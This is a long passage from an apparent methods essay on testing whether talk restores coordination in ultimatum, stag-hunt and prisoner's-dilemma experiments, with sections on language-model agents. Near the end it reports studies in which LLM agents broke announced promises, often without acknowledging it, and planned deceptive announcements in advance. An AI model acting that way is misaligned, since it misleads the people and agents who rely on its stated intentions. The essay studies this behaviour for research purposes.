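Average offers were nearly the same after small talk and free talk, but the smallest offers responders would accept moved in opposite directions. After small talk, responders would accept less than those who had not talked. After free talk, they held out for almost half, and proposers offered exactly half three times in four. Free talk seems to have helped the players agree on an equal split, while small talk seems to have made them more generous or more lenient. An experimenter who counted only refusals would have missed this difference.

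The responder figures come from 16 decisions in each arm, apparently four by each of four people. Zultan's later *Strategic and social pre-play communication in the ultimatum game* (2012) repeated and extended the experiment. Free talk again changed what responders would accept, but small talk did not, so the leniency after small talk in the table may have been chance. The finding that responders were tougher after free talk is more reliable.

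Participants can still learn about each other from a conversation in which one topic is banned. Schmidt and Zultan note that a proposer might judge from a responder's manner that she would refuse a low offer, and so offer more for purely strategic reasons. In their experiment, the first conversation took place before participants learned the rules of the game. This prevents strategic talk without monitoring, but it works only once.

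In *Social communication and discrimination*, Greiner, Güth and Zultan let two potential recipients appear before an anonymous donor, who then decided how much to give each of them. Silent video did not change the average gift, but it led donors to favour one recipient over the other based on an impression. A comparison of average gifts alone would have suggested that silent video had no effect.

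Schmidt and Zultan also tried one-way small talk, in which one player watched and listened while the other spoke. Responders refused 24% of offers when the proposer had talked and 27% when the responder had, compared with 12.5% when the players had no contact. The player who listened appeared to become more accommodating than the one who spoke, although much of this evidence was not statistically significant. If real messages go in only one direction, the small talk in the control arm should go the same way.

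### Placebo text for language models

Language models make some of these controls much easier, because an experimenter can change one sentence in the text a model read before its decision and have it decide again.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) compared a message arm with a silent arm in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates were less erratic with messages for most combinations of model and framing. Lorè and Heydari described this as a general mechanism, but their design could not separate the effect of the messages from that of the extra text and the extra step.

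Later that year, Lorè and colleagues had each of 19,200 pairs of agents play ten rounds of one of four games: the prisoner's dilemma, chicken (which they call Snowdrift), the stag hunt or Harmony. Each game appeared in six framings, such as rival firms, close friends or neighbouring nations. The main measure was how often an agent switched action from one round to the next, which was 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them.

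The reduction was 45.8 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma, 51.6 in chicken, 38.7 in the stag hunt and 43.5 in Harmony. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that messages work by removing doubt about the partner. If they did, the reduction should have been largest in the stag hunt, where it was smallest, and absent in Harmony, where the same action is best whatever the partner does. Talk also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 59% to 82%, so an experimenter who used these models to tell uncertainty from conflict would have reached the same conclusion in every game.

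Switching was oddly frequent in the silent arm. An agent that chose at random, independently each round, would switch at most half the time on average, yet Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94% of the time and Granite 3.3 8B 92%. In Harmony, most pairs of perfect alternators moved in step, both choosing the good action and then both choosing the bad one, a pattern that partners copying each other's last move could not produce. The models may simply have avoided repeating the letter they had just written, but the experimenters could not check this because they always labelled the actions A and B in that order. Talk reduced switching in these two models, though perhaps not by changing anything to do with strategy. In Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B, talk reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 points, and in five combinations of game and framing, all involving friends or colleagues, it increased switching.

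The two arms also differed in much more than the partner's message. The message arm's instructions contained a long passage explaining that messages were strategic, not binding and open to doubt. Agents in that arm wrote something before every choice, while silent agents answered with a single letter. The instructions also forbade agents to reveal their intended action, so these messages could not serve the same function as the announcements in the human experiments.

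#### Replaying the decisions

To find out what the messages contributed, Lorè and colleagues rescored each of 38,400 decisions from the message arm under seven conditions, changing only the text immediately before the choice. The placebo was four plain facts, such as that grass is green and that seven is odd, presented either as unrelated text or as a message from the partner.

For each version they recorded the probability *p* that the model would choose A. From this they calculated the chance that it would switch between two successive rounds, *p*(1 − *p*′) + (1 − *p*)*p*′, where *p*′ is the probability in the next round. A model that chooses A with probability 0.9 in both rounds has an 18% chance of switching. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the chance is 82%. The table shows how much each kind of text reduced this chance, in percentage points, compared with no message. Negative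 numbers mean that the text made switching more likely.

| Text shown before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Partner's message, presented as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Agent's own message, presented as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
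| Plain facts, presented as unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Plain facts, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, strategic content clearly mattered, but the size of its effect depends on the placebo. The real message beat the unrelated text by 5.5 points and the same text presented as the partner's message by 21.1. Lorè and colleagues emphasise the larger figure because that comparison keeps the format constant and changes only the content. But a partner who recites facts about grass during a negotiation is not neutral, and receiving such a message made all four models less steady than receiving none. Plain facts labelled as unrelated are probably closer to an inert placebo, and on that comparison more than half of Qwen's gain came from having any extra text.

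Falcon did slightly better with unrelated facts than with real messages. In Gemma and Granite the latest message had almost no effect.

The two rows with the wrong sender show whether it matters who a message appears to come from, which the placebo cannot show. Qwen responded as strongly to its own words in its partner's name as to the partner's real message. The partner was a copy of the same model, so the two messages were presumably much alike, but the result still means that Qwen wasn't learning anything specific to this partner. When the partner's words appeared as Qwen's own, the effect was two thirds smaller.

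Lorè and colleagues also split each effect into how undecided the model was within a round and how far its probabilities moved between rounds. Unrelated text helped Qwen mostly by making each choice more definite (6.4 of the 7.4 points). Real messages did that too, but 4.2 of their 12.9 points came from keeping Qwen's probabilities steadier between rounds.

These effects are far smaller than the 83 points by which talk reduced Qwen's switching over whole games, and Granite's 73.5-point reduction has no counterpart in the replays. One reason is that the replays start from games in which the agents had already been talking and had mostly settled down. Another is that every replay, including the one without a message, kept the long instructions about messaging and the record of earlier rounds. Either the instructions or the record could be responsible for much of the original effect. A silent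 arm with the same instructions would have tested the effect of the instructions directly.

The effect of a message also depended on the partner's last action. In a further set of replays, that action was A or B, and the current message promised either to seek mutual benefit or to put the sender's own score first. After A, the selfish message made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch than the generous one did, and after B it made Gemma 24.3 points less likely. Averaging over both histories hides much of this difference, so an experimenter who reports only the average can mistake a model that responds strongly to messages for one that ignores them.

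Finally, Lorè and colleagues looked inside Qwen and Falcon. They found the component of each model's internal activity that distinguished generous messages from selfish ones, and removed it whenever the model chose an action in the prisoner's dilemma. At one late layer, Qwen's switching rose from 6% to 70%. Falcon's rose by as much as 58 points. But they did not remove a random component of the same size for comparison, so this experiment lacks a placebo of its own. (Removing the corresponding component at earlier layers had no reliable effect, which is some reassurance.)

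### Telling agents that the channel is limited

Knowing about a communication channel can have an effect separate from that of the messages sent through it. In El Mir and colleagues' four-player stag hunt, hiding some of the messages did far more damage when the agents knew that messages were being hidden.

The undisclosed arm hid some of the messages and also left out the number of players. The second omission matters because it may have made the game look easier. An agent that knows it has three partners must be about 67% sure of each before it hunts stag. An agent that hears only from the hub and has never read how many players there are might reasonably suppose that it has one partner, in which case 30% is enough.

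Their own results allow a rough check. When every agent heard all the others, no messages were hidden, and the undisclosed prompt apparently differed from the ordinary one only in not stating the number of players. In that condition, all four agents hunted stag in 100% of rounds with the undisclosed prompt, against 77% with the ordinary one. Leaving out the number seems to have raised the rate by about 23 percentage points, though the margin of error is wide with 20 games in each arm.

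The question in the disclosed prompt about whether it was "safe to cooperate" probably did little to lower the rate by itself. It appears to have been there even when all the players could hear each other, and the rate was then 70%, not far below 77%. So El Mir and colleagues are probably right that knowing about hidden messages caused most of the drop. To confirm this, an experimenter would have to state the number of players in both arms or in neither. Stating it in both has a drawback, because an agent that knows it has three partners and sees two messages will notice that one is missing.

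When a test removes an existing channel, the announcement that it is gone may itself make agents more cautious. The experimenter will then overestimate the effect of the messages.

### A minimum set of arms

With people, three arms are enough for most purposes:

1. A silent arm in which participants have the payoffs in front of them for as long as the others talk.
2. An arm that chats for the same time on a set topic, through the same medium and in the same direction as the real messages.
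3. The arm with the real channel.

The second arm minus the first gives the effect of contact, and the third minus the second gives the effect of talking about the game. Participants should not learn what the game is until after the chat, or the experimenter should check the transcripts for hints about it.

Language models need a slightly different set, and four arms cover it:

1. A silent arm whose instructions match those of the message arm in length and tone, with the same statement of the rules and the number of players.
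2. An arm in which each agent writes its message as usual but nobody receives it. This gives the agent the same chance to put its thoughts into words.
3. An arm in which each agent receives a real message from another run of the same game, in its partner's name.
4. The arm with the real channel.

The third of these is better than irrelevant facts because the message at least makes sense, but it is informative only if messages vary. In one of Charness's stag hunts, all 120 messages announced stag, so swapping them between pairs would have changed nothing, even though the messages reassured the players. When the messages are nearly all alike, the experimenter has to rely on the second arm.

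The replays differed so much between four models of similar size that a control run on one model is weak evidence about another. All four arms therefore have to use the models whose breakdown is being investigated, and they should also be run on at least one game like Harmony, where there is nothing to coordinate. If the real channel helps as much there as in the game of interest, the messages are helping in some way other than by resolving doubt about the partner.

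## Telling changed beliefs from changed motives

Control arms can show that the content of the messages mattered, but not whether it changed what the players expected or what they wanted. The communication test depends on this distinction because an improvement after talk is supposed to indicate strategic uncertainty. The strongest objection to the test is that talk also helps where the payoffs conflict.

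Meeting and talking before play raises cooperation by an estimated 40 percentage points on average in the prisoner's dilemma and in public goods games, where a common pot benefits the whole group but each member earns more by paying nothing into it. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) cites two meta-analyses for this estimate, Sally (1995) and Balliet (2010).

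Messages that only name an action have much less effect, and seeing the other players also seems to matter. In one public goods experiment that Agranov describes, groups that could hear but not see each other did significantly worse than groups that met in person or by video.

Balliet found that talk helps more in larger groups. If talk worked mainly by removing doubt about the others, it should help less in larger groups, where there are more people to doubt. According to Agranov, the reason for this pattern is still unclear.

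### Four explanations

Talk may reduce social distance, so the other player is no longer an anonymous stranger. It may help players recognise who is cooperative. It may lead them to make promises they dislike breaking, or make them feel guilty about disappointing someone counting on them.

Of these, only recognising cooperative people works by removing doubt about the partner. Many people cooperate if they expect the other player to, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt for them. In that case, a test that attributes the breakdown to uncertainty is correct. Social distance, promises and guilt change how much a player wants to cooperate, and could do so even if the player already knew the partner's move.

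### Guilt or a broken promise

In the trust game described earlier, player B could keep $14 or roll a die, which cost B $4 and was worth $10 on average to player A. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) used this game to test guilt aversion, the idea that people dislike giving others less than those others expected.

Let *t* be B's estimate of the probability A assigns to B rolling, and let *g* be B's sensitivity to guilt. B thinks A expects 10*t* dollars. Keeping the money leaves A with nothing, so guilt lowers B's utility by 10*gt*. B therefore rolls if 14 − 10*gt* < 10, or *gt* > 0.4.

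When B could write to A, B's average estimate rose from 46% to 64%, which lowered the value of *g* above which B would roll from 0.87 to 0.63. More B players did roll, as the earlier comparison of message formats showed. The share of B players who rolled also rose, from 25% to 49%, in a version where A gave up more by trusting B. When A wrote to B, B rolled no more often than without messages.

If guilt aversion is right, a message can change B's motives by changing B's beliefs about what A expects, rather than about what A will do. An experimenter who elicits beliefs should therefore ask players separately what they think their partner will do and what they think their partner expects of them.

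B players who rolled gave higher estimates than those who kept the money (73% against 45% when B could write). But people who intend to roll may assume that A expected it, and Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design cannot rule this out. A dislike of breaking promises could also explain the data, since B players who promised to roll did so 79% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. Concern about onlookers is a less likely explanation, since *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind rerun with results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

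Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated guilt from promise-keeping by switching partners. Pairs of students in Jena exchanged short messages, and a random draw then made one of them the dictator and the other the recipient. In half the pairs, Vanberg then gave the dictator a recipient from another pair. Only dictators knew about the switch, so it could not affect recipients' expectations. Dictators could also read the new recipient's earlier conversation. They then chose between the same two options, in euros, while recipients made no choice. The table shows the choices of dictators who had promised to roll.

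| | Same recipient | New recipient with a promise from someone else | New recipient without a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator's estimate of the recipient's confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Dictators who rolled | 73% | 54% | 52% |

Dictators who had made a promise rolled 19 percentage points less often for a stranger holding someone else's promise than for their own partner, and they rolled less often for the stranger in all six sessions. If they only wanted to avoid disappointing people, they would have treated the two about equally well. Dictators who had promised nothing rolled 52% to 56% of the time in all three situations. People therefore seem to dislike breaking a promise to the person they made it to.

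Guilt may still play a part. A switched dictator knows that the promise was to somebody else, so the experiment cannot rule out that expectations matter when a person's own promise created them.

Vanberg's game also shows that talk can change behavior even when there is no strategic uncertainty to remove. In separate sessions without switching, messages raised the share who rolled from 51% to 74%. Learning what the recipient would do cannot explain any of that increase, because the recipient had no decision to make.

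Promises may also reveal who is trustworthy more than they commit people to behaving that way. In a trust-game experiment by Ismayilov and Potters, described by He and colleagues, people tended to keep promises that they knew the experimenters had never delivered. Participants in a control group with irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy.

### Splitting the effect of a conversation

He and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma in Amsterdam in which mutual cooperation paid €8 each and mutual defection €4 each. A lone defector earned €12 and the partner nothing. Each participant played once. Participants estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate, on a scale from 0 to 100, before the two met and again after they had met and made their choices.

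| Arm | Contact before choosing | Cooperated | Belief before meeting | Belief after meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 21% | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| Silent | Ten seconds without talking | 24% | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Restricted | Two minutes of talk without promises | 43% | 44.5 | 55.0 |
| Unrestricted | Two minutes of free talk | 77% | 51.9 | 70.2 |

Participants in the baseline arm also met their partner, but only after choosing. Everyone therefore knew they would have to face the other person, and the silent arm added only the chance to see them first. Seeing them first made almost no difference, which counts against social distance as an explanation. Bohnet and Frey had earlier found an effect of silent identification, but their anonymous players never met, so He and colleagues attribute that effect to concern for reputation.

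In the restricted arm, people could not say anything that their choice in the game might turn into a lie. They could not say "I promise to cooperate", for example, but they could discuss the game and each other. The rule was hard to enforce, and 13 of the 50 pairs admitted breaking it. He and colleagues dropped those pairs, although including them would have given a similar cooperation rate (40%).

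To split the total effect, they plotted the share of participants who cooperated against how likely those participants thought their partner was to cooperate. The curve rises from about zero among the most pessimistic to nearly one among the most optimistic. Someone who learns that their partner is cooperative moves along this curve. A binding promise raises the curve, because it makes the person more willing to cooperate at any given belief.

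The curves for the three arms without promises were very similar, and the curve for the free-talk arm was higher. If participants in that arm had held the same beliefs but followed the lower curve, 62.4% of them would have cooperated, 14.6 points below the actual rate. He et al. attribute this difference, 26% of the 56-point gain over the baseline, to commitment, and the other 74% of the gain to recognising cooperative people. The abstract of the published version, *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (2017), gives the same ranking without the percentages.

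The split probably understates the role of promises. Free talk produced 34 points more cooperation than talk without promises, and commitment in the narrow sense explains only 14.6 of them. Most of the rest came from more optimistic beliefs, but participants who heard a promise had good reason for that optimism, since about nine in ten people who made one kept it. The optimism would have had little basis if nobody minded breaking promises. Attributing all 34 points to promises would put their share at 61%.

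The belief measure may also be biased, because participants gave their second estimate after choosing and were not paid for accuracy. Defectors may therefore have reported low expectations to justify themselves. He and colleagues reply that the reported beliefs also predicted what the partner did, which excuses alone would not. This reply is less convincing for free talk, where partners' choices were correlated (0.47), so an excuse that matched a person's own choice would often match the partner's too.

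Some of the best evidence for changed motives comes from the participants whom a separate test classed as selfish. In the baseline they cooperated far less than those classed as social, by about 41 points after adjusting for other characteristics. With free talk the gap was about 14 points. Both groups held the same average beliefs in every arm, so beliefs cannot explain why the selfish participants caught up. (Only about 15 people in the baseline counted as social.)

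### Hopeful and certain

Talk can also change how sure players are without changing the average belief. In the first stag hunt, Artemis needs to be 7/8 sure that Calliope will hunt stag before she will do so herself. If everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that their partner will hunt stag, nobody hunts stag. Suppose that after a conversation half of them put the chance at 95% and the other half at 5%. The average is still 50%, but half the players now hunt stag. An experimenter who compared only average beliefs would wrongly conclude that talk had worked by some means other than changing beliefs.

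Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024), in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, measured participants' certainty separately from their expectations. In Potsdam, 144 participants played a prisoner's dilemma without talking, then another with a new partner after a five-minute chat. They reported which action they expected from their partner and how sure they were, from 0% (a blind guess) to 100% (absolute certainty).

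| | Without talk | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the partner to cooperate | 56% | 76% | 86% |
| Average certainty | 70% | 77% | 89% |
| Cooperated | 44% | – | 64% |

Two thirds of the rise in participants' optimism about their partners' cooperation came before the chat began, because they expected the chat to help. An experimenter who asked for beliefs only just before and just after the chat would therefore miss most of the change. Participants were also too optimistic. After the chat, they put the chance that their partner had cooperated at 79% on average, but the actual rate was 64%.

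Optimists who were surer of their partner were more likely to cooperate after the chat, but not in the game without talk. Bruttel and Petrishcheva suggest that confidence makes people cooperate only if they care about their partner's payoff, and that talk makes them care. If so, talk changed both beliefs and motives. However, the study did not directly test whether the effect of certainty differed between the two games, and the game without talk always came first.

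A change in beliefs does not show that uncertainty caused the breakdown. In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* (Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström, 2018), one player could announce an intention in each of eight games. Messages changed beliefs and behaviour even in games that players could in principle solve by repeatedly ruling out inferior options. Senders also used messages to coordinate and to deceive, so a listener's new belief may be false.

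### Separating the channels in practice

An experimenter can combine four procedures, each of which gives a different result depending on whether talk changed beliefs or motives.

| Procedure | If talk changed beliefs | If talk changed motives |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit beliefs about the partner's move, with and without talk | Cooperation rises as far as the new beliefs predict | Cooperation rises at the same belief |
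| Ask for one choice if the partner cooperates and another if the partner defects | The answers stay the same | The answers change |
| Reveal the partner's move, then let the player choose | Messages make no difference | Messages still matter |
| Switch partners after the messages and show players what the new partner wrote | Cooperation stays high | Cooperation falls |

Asking players what they would do against each of their partner's possible moves is probably the most useful of these for a prisoner's dilemma. Doubt about the partner cannot affect the answers, because each answer takes the partner's move as given. A player who would cooperate with a cooperative partner even without talk only needed reassurance. If players would exploit a cooperator without talk but not after it, talk has changed what they want. Using different people in each arm is safer, because people who answer twice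 may try to be consistent.

Switching partners needs care in games where both players move, because it removes the player's promise to the partner along with the information about the partner. Vanberg's procedure suggests telling only one player about the switch and showing that player the new partner's messages. The new partner still believes the original promise applies, so the informed player has similar information about what the new partner will do but has made them no promise.

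Paying players for accurate predictions can also cause a problem, because they can use their predictions as insurance against a bad outcome in the game. Bruttel and Petrishcheva avoided this by paying for one decision or one prediction, drawn at random. Charness and Dufwenberg mentioned predictions only after everyone had chosen, so asking about them could not influence the choices.

### What a motive is for a language model

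It makes sense to ask whether a message changed a person's expectations or preferences, because the person had both before it arrived. A language model bases its choice on all the text it receives, including its instructions and its partner's message. It may therefore treat "Let's both choose A" as an instruction, without forming any view of what its partner will do.

Models do seem to treat promises this way. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that larger models, and those that reason before answering, dropped a commitment when anyone in a group chat directly told them to. Nearly all models took a promise up again when a bystander told them to. Smaller models kept a promise even after its recipient released them from it. Someone who felt bound to a particular person, like Vanberg's dictators, would care who was speaking.

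Models also act on their beliefs less reliably than the human experiments assume. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models often failed to choose the action their beliefs implied, whether the researchers asked for those beliefs or read them from the model's internal activity. Pushing that activity toward a particular belief had only a weak effect on the models' choices, and stating the belief in the prompt did not consistently improve their play.

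*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports a closer link between a model's belief about its opponent and its final action, which were correlated in most of the repeated games it covers. But against an opponent that moved at random, the model identified the opponent's strategy only 26% of the time and still chose the best action 87% of the time, because defecting was the safe choice under uncertainty.

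A model's promise is weak evidence of commitment. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine frontier models on every possible combination of announcements in six games. The models departed from the announced action in about 57% of scenarios, and most models gave no sign in their text that they knew they were breaking a promise. Some of these departures benefited everyone, so the figure is not a rate of selfish lying. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had agents write a private plan before announcing anything. In the settings with the most deception, agents had already planned over 90% of their departures from what they announced. An experimenter can use such a plan as a record of what the agent intended before it heard from anyone.

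None of these studies measures a model's belief about its partner just before and just after a message. An experimenter could do so, and separate the belief from the pull of the words, in four steps:

1. Without any messages, tell the model that its partner will cooperate with probability 10%, 50% or 95%, in a game where the best choice depends on this, and check that its choices change. If they do not, changed beliefs are unlikely to explain what messages do.
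2. Copy the run just before and just after the message arrives, and ask each copy how likely the partner is to cooperate. The original run continues without seeing the question, so the question cannot affect its choice.
3. Tell the model that its partner is a program that always cooperates, and compare its choices with and without the message.
4. Present the same sentence as coming from a bystander who knows nothing about the partner. If it works as well as the partner's message, the model is probably following the words.

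The copies in the second step may report beliefs that do not affect the original's choice. The other three steps compare only the model's behavior, so they deserve more weight if the results disagree.

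## Testing with costly signals when words fail

Players may fail to coordinate after exchanging free messages because they want different things, or because they want the same thing but don't believe each other. An experimenter can often tell which by letting players back up their messages with something they would lose if they lied.

In the first stag hunt, a false promise to hunt stag earns Artemis 8 instead of 7 if Calliope believes it. Suppose sending the promise costs her 1.5. If she pays and then chases rabbits, she gets at most 6.5, less than the 7 she could have had by staying silent. If she pays and they both hunt stag, she gets 7.5. Only a stag hunter has a reason to pay, so the price makes the promise self-signalling. Any price between 1 and 2 has this effect. But at a price of 1.5, Artemis has to be 94% sure that Calliope will understand before paying is worthwhile.

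In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate isn't credible however much a player pays to send it, because the player still earns more by defecting. So if a costly message works where a free one failed, the players probably had reason to coordinate but doubted each other's word.

### Turning down a sure payoff

A player can also send a signal by giving something up. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) describes a classic example based on battle of the sexes. Pat can either stay at home, which gives Pat and Chris 2 each, or go out and play the game with the earlier payoffs of 3 and 1. Chris learns only that Pat has gone out.

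Pat would earn at most 1 by going out to the opera, which is less than Pat would earn by staying at home. So if Pat is rational and goes out, Pat must be going to the fight. Chris can work this out and does better by going there too, earning 1 instead of 0. Pat can foresee this, so Pat goes to the fight and earns 3.

This reasoning is called forward induction. Players assume that an earlier choice was rational and use it to predict the next one. It works here only because the sure payoff from staying at home lies between 1 and 3. If that payoff were 0.5, Pat would prefer either meeting to staying at home, and Chris would learn nothing from Pat's decision to go out.

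### Paying, and choosing not to pay

Ben-Porath and Dekel showed in 1992 that the same logic applies if a player can publicly destroy some of their own money before the game. Suppose Pat can't stay at home but can burn 1.

1. If Pat burns 1 and goes to the opera, Pat earns nothing at best. Pat could do at least as well by keeping the money and going to the fight. So if Chris sees the money burn, Chris should expect Pat at the fight and go there.
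2. Pat can therefore count on earning 3 − 1 = 2 by burning the money.
3. If Pat doesn't burn it, Pat must expect to earn more than 2. The opera pays Pat only 1, so Chris should again expect Pat at the fight.

Pat gets 3 without burning anything. Burning would now guarantee Pat 2, so choosing not to burn has the same effect as turning down the evening at home.

The argument weakens if both players can pay, because a player might pay in the hope that the other will pay too, and then play safe when that doesn't happen. In stronger versions of forward induction, players start from a settled pattern of play and work out why someone would depart from it. Take the earlier stag hunt with payoffs of 800 and 1,000, and let a message cost 100. If nobody pays and everyone hunts rabbits, a player who pays must be expecting 900 from stag. If everybody pays and hunts stag, a player who doesn't pay must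 be expecting more than 900, again from stag. Among the patterns without randomisation, the only one that survives both arguments is that nobody pays and everyone hunts stag.

### Outside options in the laboratory

In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) let one player take a sure payoff instead of playing the game. The option changed how people played, but the researchers found "only limited support" for forward induction. Offering the option to just one player also drew attention to that player's favourite outcome.

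Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, reports another part of the study in which neither player gave up anything. One player chose first, and the other knew this but not what the first had chosen. First movers chose their own favourite outcome 88% of the time, compared with 62% when both players chose at once. Second movers gave way 70% of the time, compared with 35%. If the choices were independent, pairs would have coordinated about 65% of the time instead of 46%. Knowing who moved first may work much like a third party's advice, by pointing both players to the same outcome.

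Shahriar (2011), in *The Power of an Outside Option that Generates a Focal Point*, notes that an outside option favours the player who holds it even when it pays less than either way of coordinating, so that turning it down should tell the other player nothing. If coordination improves when an outside option is added, this is therefore only weak evidence that the players had disbelieved each other's words, unless a worthless option fails to produce the same improvement.

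Forward induction has a mixed record in other experiments too. According to Blume and colleagues, in a stag hunt where one player could take a sure payoff instead, pairs who played the game mostly hunted stag. But in a later battle of the sexes, players often took the outside option, contrary to forward induction. Huck and Müller's 2005 test of money burning supported Ben-Porath and Dekel's prediction when participants saw the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they saw it as a payoff table. In Balkenborg and Nagel's *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (2008), a rival theory by Harsanyi and Selten fitted the data much better. In a market-entry experiment by Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), forward-induction reasoning influenced most participants, but incumbent firms kept the market, contrary to its prediction.

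### Bidding for a place

*An Evolutionary Approach to Tacit Communication* (Kim, 1994) describes an experiment in which Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) had 18 people bid for nine places in a game. Each of the nine players chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned most by matching the group's median. Everyone preferred a high median, since each player earned $0.70 if all chose 1 and $1.30 if all chose 7. The price of a place started at 65 cents and rose until only nine bidders were left.

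Without the auction, groups never started at the efficient outcome, and the first median tended to persist. With the auction, first-round prices were between $0.95 and $1.24, and all but one of the first medians were below 7. Over later rounds the price rose, and the median rose with it until the median reached 7. Players could learn something about each other from the price, because a bidder who pays more than $1.20 can make money only if the median is 7.

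Three features of the auction complicate this interpretation:

- **It selects optimists.** The nine people willing to pay most are probably those who expect the best outcome, so their success doesn't show that the original 18 could have coordinated.
- **It takes most of the gain.** At a price above $1.20, each player keeps less than 10 cents a round. Nine players who settled on an effort of 4 without an auction would have earned $1.00 each.
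- **It creates losses to avoid.** A group that has paid $1.05 a head loses money at any effort from 1 to 4, so players may rule those efforts out whatever they think the others meant by paying.

Cachon and Camerer (1996), in *Loss Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, tested the effect of losses by charging a fee to play. Coordination improved when the fee was optional, as forward induction predicts. But it also improved when the fee was compulsory, even though players can't infer anyone's plans from a compulsory payment. Cachon and Camerer conclude that people expect others to avoid strategies that always lose money.

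### Messages with a price

Blume and colleagues varied the price of messages in the 800-and-1,000 stag hunt. In Pittsburgh, 250 participants played 40 rounds with randomly drawn partners. In four of the five arms, each player could name an action or stay silent before choosing. A message was free or cost 10, 100 or 300, depending on the arm. The highest price was more than the 200 a player could gain by moving from rabbits to stag.

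| Arm | Sent "stag" | Hunted stag | Hunted stag when neither player sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | – | 42% | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% | Too rare to judge |
| Cost 10 | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| Cost 100 | 11% | 76% | 72% |
| Cost 300 | 5% | 28% | 23% |

Even a tiny price stopped most people from sending messages, yet they hunted stag nearly as often as when messages were free. The pattern was there from the first round, when 79% to 80% of players hunted stag with messages costing 10 or 100, compared with 53% without a channel. Most players paid nothing, so a change in wealth can't explain the result. Nor can the mere presence of a message button, because the players with 300-point messages had one too. (The no-channel figure of 42% is misleadingly high, since in one of the three sessions 85% of choices were stag. The other two averaged about 21%.)

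Forward induction doesn't explain all of these results. It predicts that nobody pays to send a message, but some players kept paying throughout. About a quarter of players still hunted rabbits when neither had sent a message, and in one session with a cost of 100 only 35% of choices were stag. When neither player sent a message, hunting stag earned 809 on average if messages cost 10, barely more than the 800 for rabbits, and 891 if they cost 100.

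The right way to test whether the channel mattered is to compare an affordable channel with one too expensive to be worth using. Counting messages in these arms would wrongly suggest that it hardly mattered. What silence means also depends on the price. When messages cost 10 or 100 and only one player sent one, nearly everybody hunted stag. When messages were free and only one player sent one, fewer than half did, though most of those cases involved the same three participants.

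Free messages already worked well in this game, so the experiment doesn't show that charging for messages makes them credible when free ones aren't believed. A better test would use Clark, Kay and Sefton's stag hunt, in which players gained 200 from a successful lie and kept only half their promises. A price between 200 and 300 would deter liars in that game and still leave stag hunters better off.

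*Costly Preplay Communication and Coordination in Stag-Hunt Games* (Büyükboyacı and Küçükşenel, 2017) also studies paid messages in this kind of game. Results from pairs may not carry over to groups. Blume and colleagues cite their own study of nine-player groups, where infrequent use of costly messages did more damage. They also cite an experiment by Fehr in which groups rarely voted to pay for communication and then failed to coordinate. If a costly channel doesn't help a group, the reason may be that each member hoped somebody else would pay.

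### An oath instead of a price

Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, made messages more credible without charging for them. In their game, player B could first announce a choice. Player A could then take a safe €9.75, which left B with €3, or rely on B. If A relied on B, B could make a reliable choice, which paid €10 to A and €5 to B, or an unreliable one, which paid €3 to A and €4.75 to B. B earned more from the reliable choice, but A had to be more than 96% sure that B would make it for the risk to be worth taking.

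In some sessions, participants could sign an oath to "tell the truth" before entering the laboratory. An experimenter offered it to each participant alone and told them they were free to refuse and that their earnings didn't depend on signing. About 90% of those offered the oath before sessions with messages signed it.

| Arm | Pairs reaching the efficient outcome |
|---|---|
| No messages | 41.3% |
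| No messages, oath | 35.7% |
| Messages | 52.7% |
| Messages worded as promises | 33.5% |
| Messages, oath | 75.0% |
| No messages, B replaced by a program that is always reliable | 77% |

The oath made no significant difference without messages, so it didn't simply make people more cooperative. With messages, it raised the share of rounds in which B sent an honest announcement from 76% to 94%, and A relied on B more often. A's caution without the oath was justified, because players who relied on B after ordinary messages averaged about €9.22, less than the safe payoff. Under oath, they averaged about €9.79.

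Players paired with an always-reliable program had no reason to doubt their partner, yet 23% still played safe. Talk alone closed about a third of the gap between 41.3% and the 77% who did not play safe with the program, and talk under oath closed about 94% of it. The remaining failures look more like incapacity than strategic uncertainty. An experimenter who tested only ordinary messages would have seen a modest improvement and might have suspected a conflict of interest.

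The main limitation is that B earned most by being reliable, so honesty did not conflict with self-interest. Jacquemet and colleagues leave open whether an oath would keep people honest when they could earn more by lying. An oath may change motives as well as beliefs, if people dislike breaking it. The experimental arms also ran at different times.

### Adding a costly arm

If free messages fail to restore coordination, an experimenter can rerun the game with a price or an oath, but needs more treatment arms to rule out other explanations for any improvement.

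| Other explanation | Arm that tests it |
|---|---|
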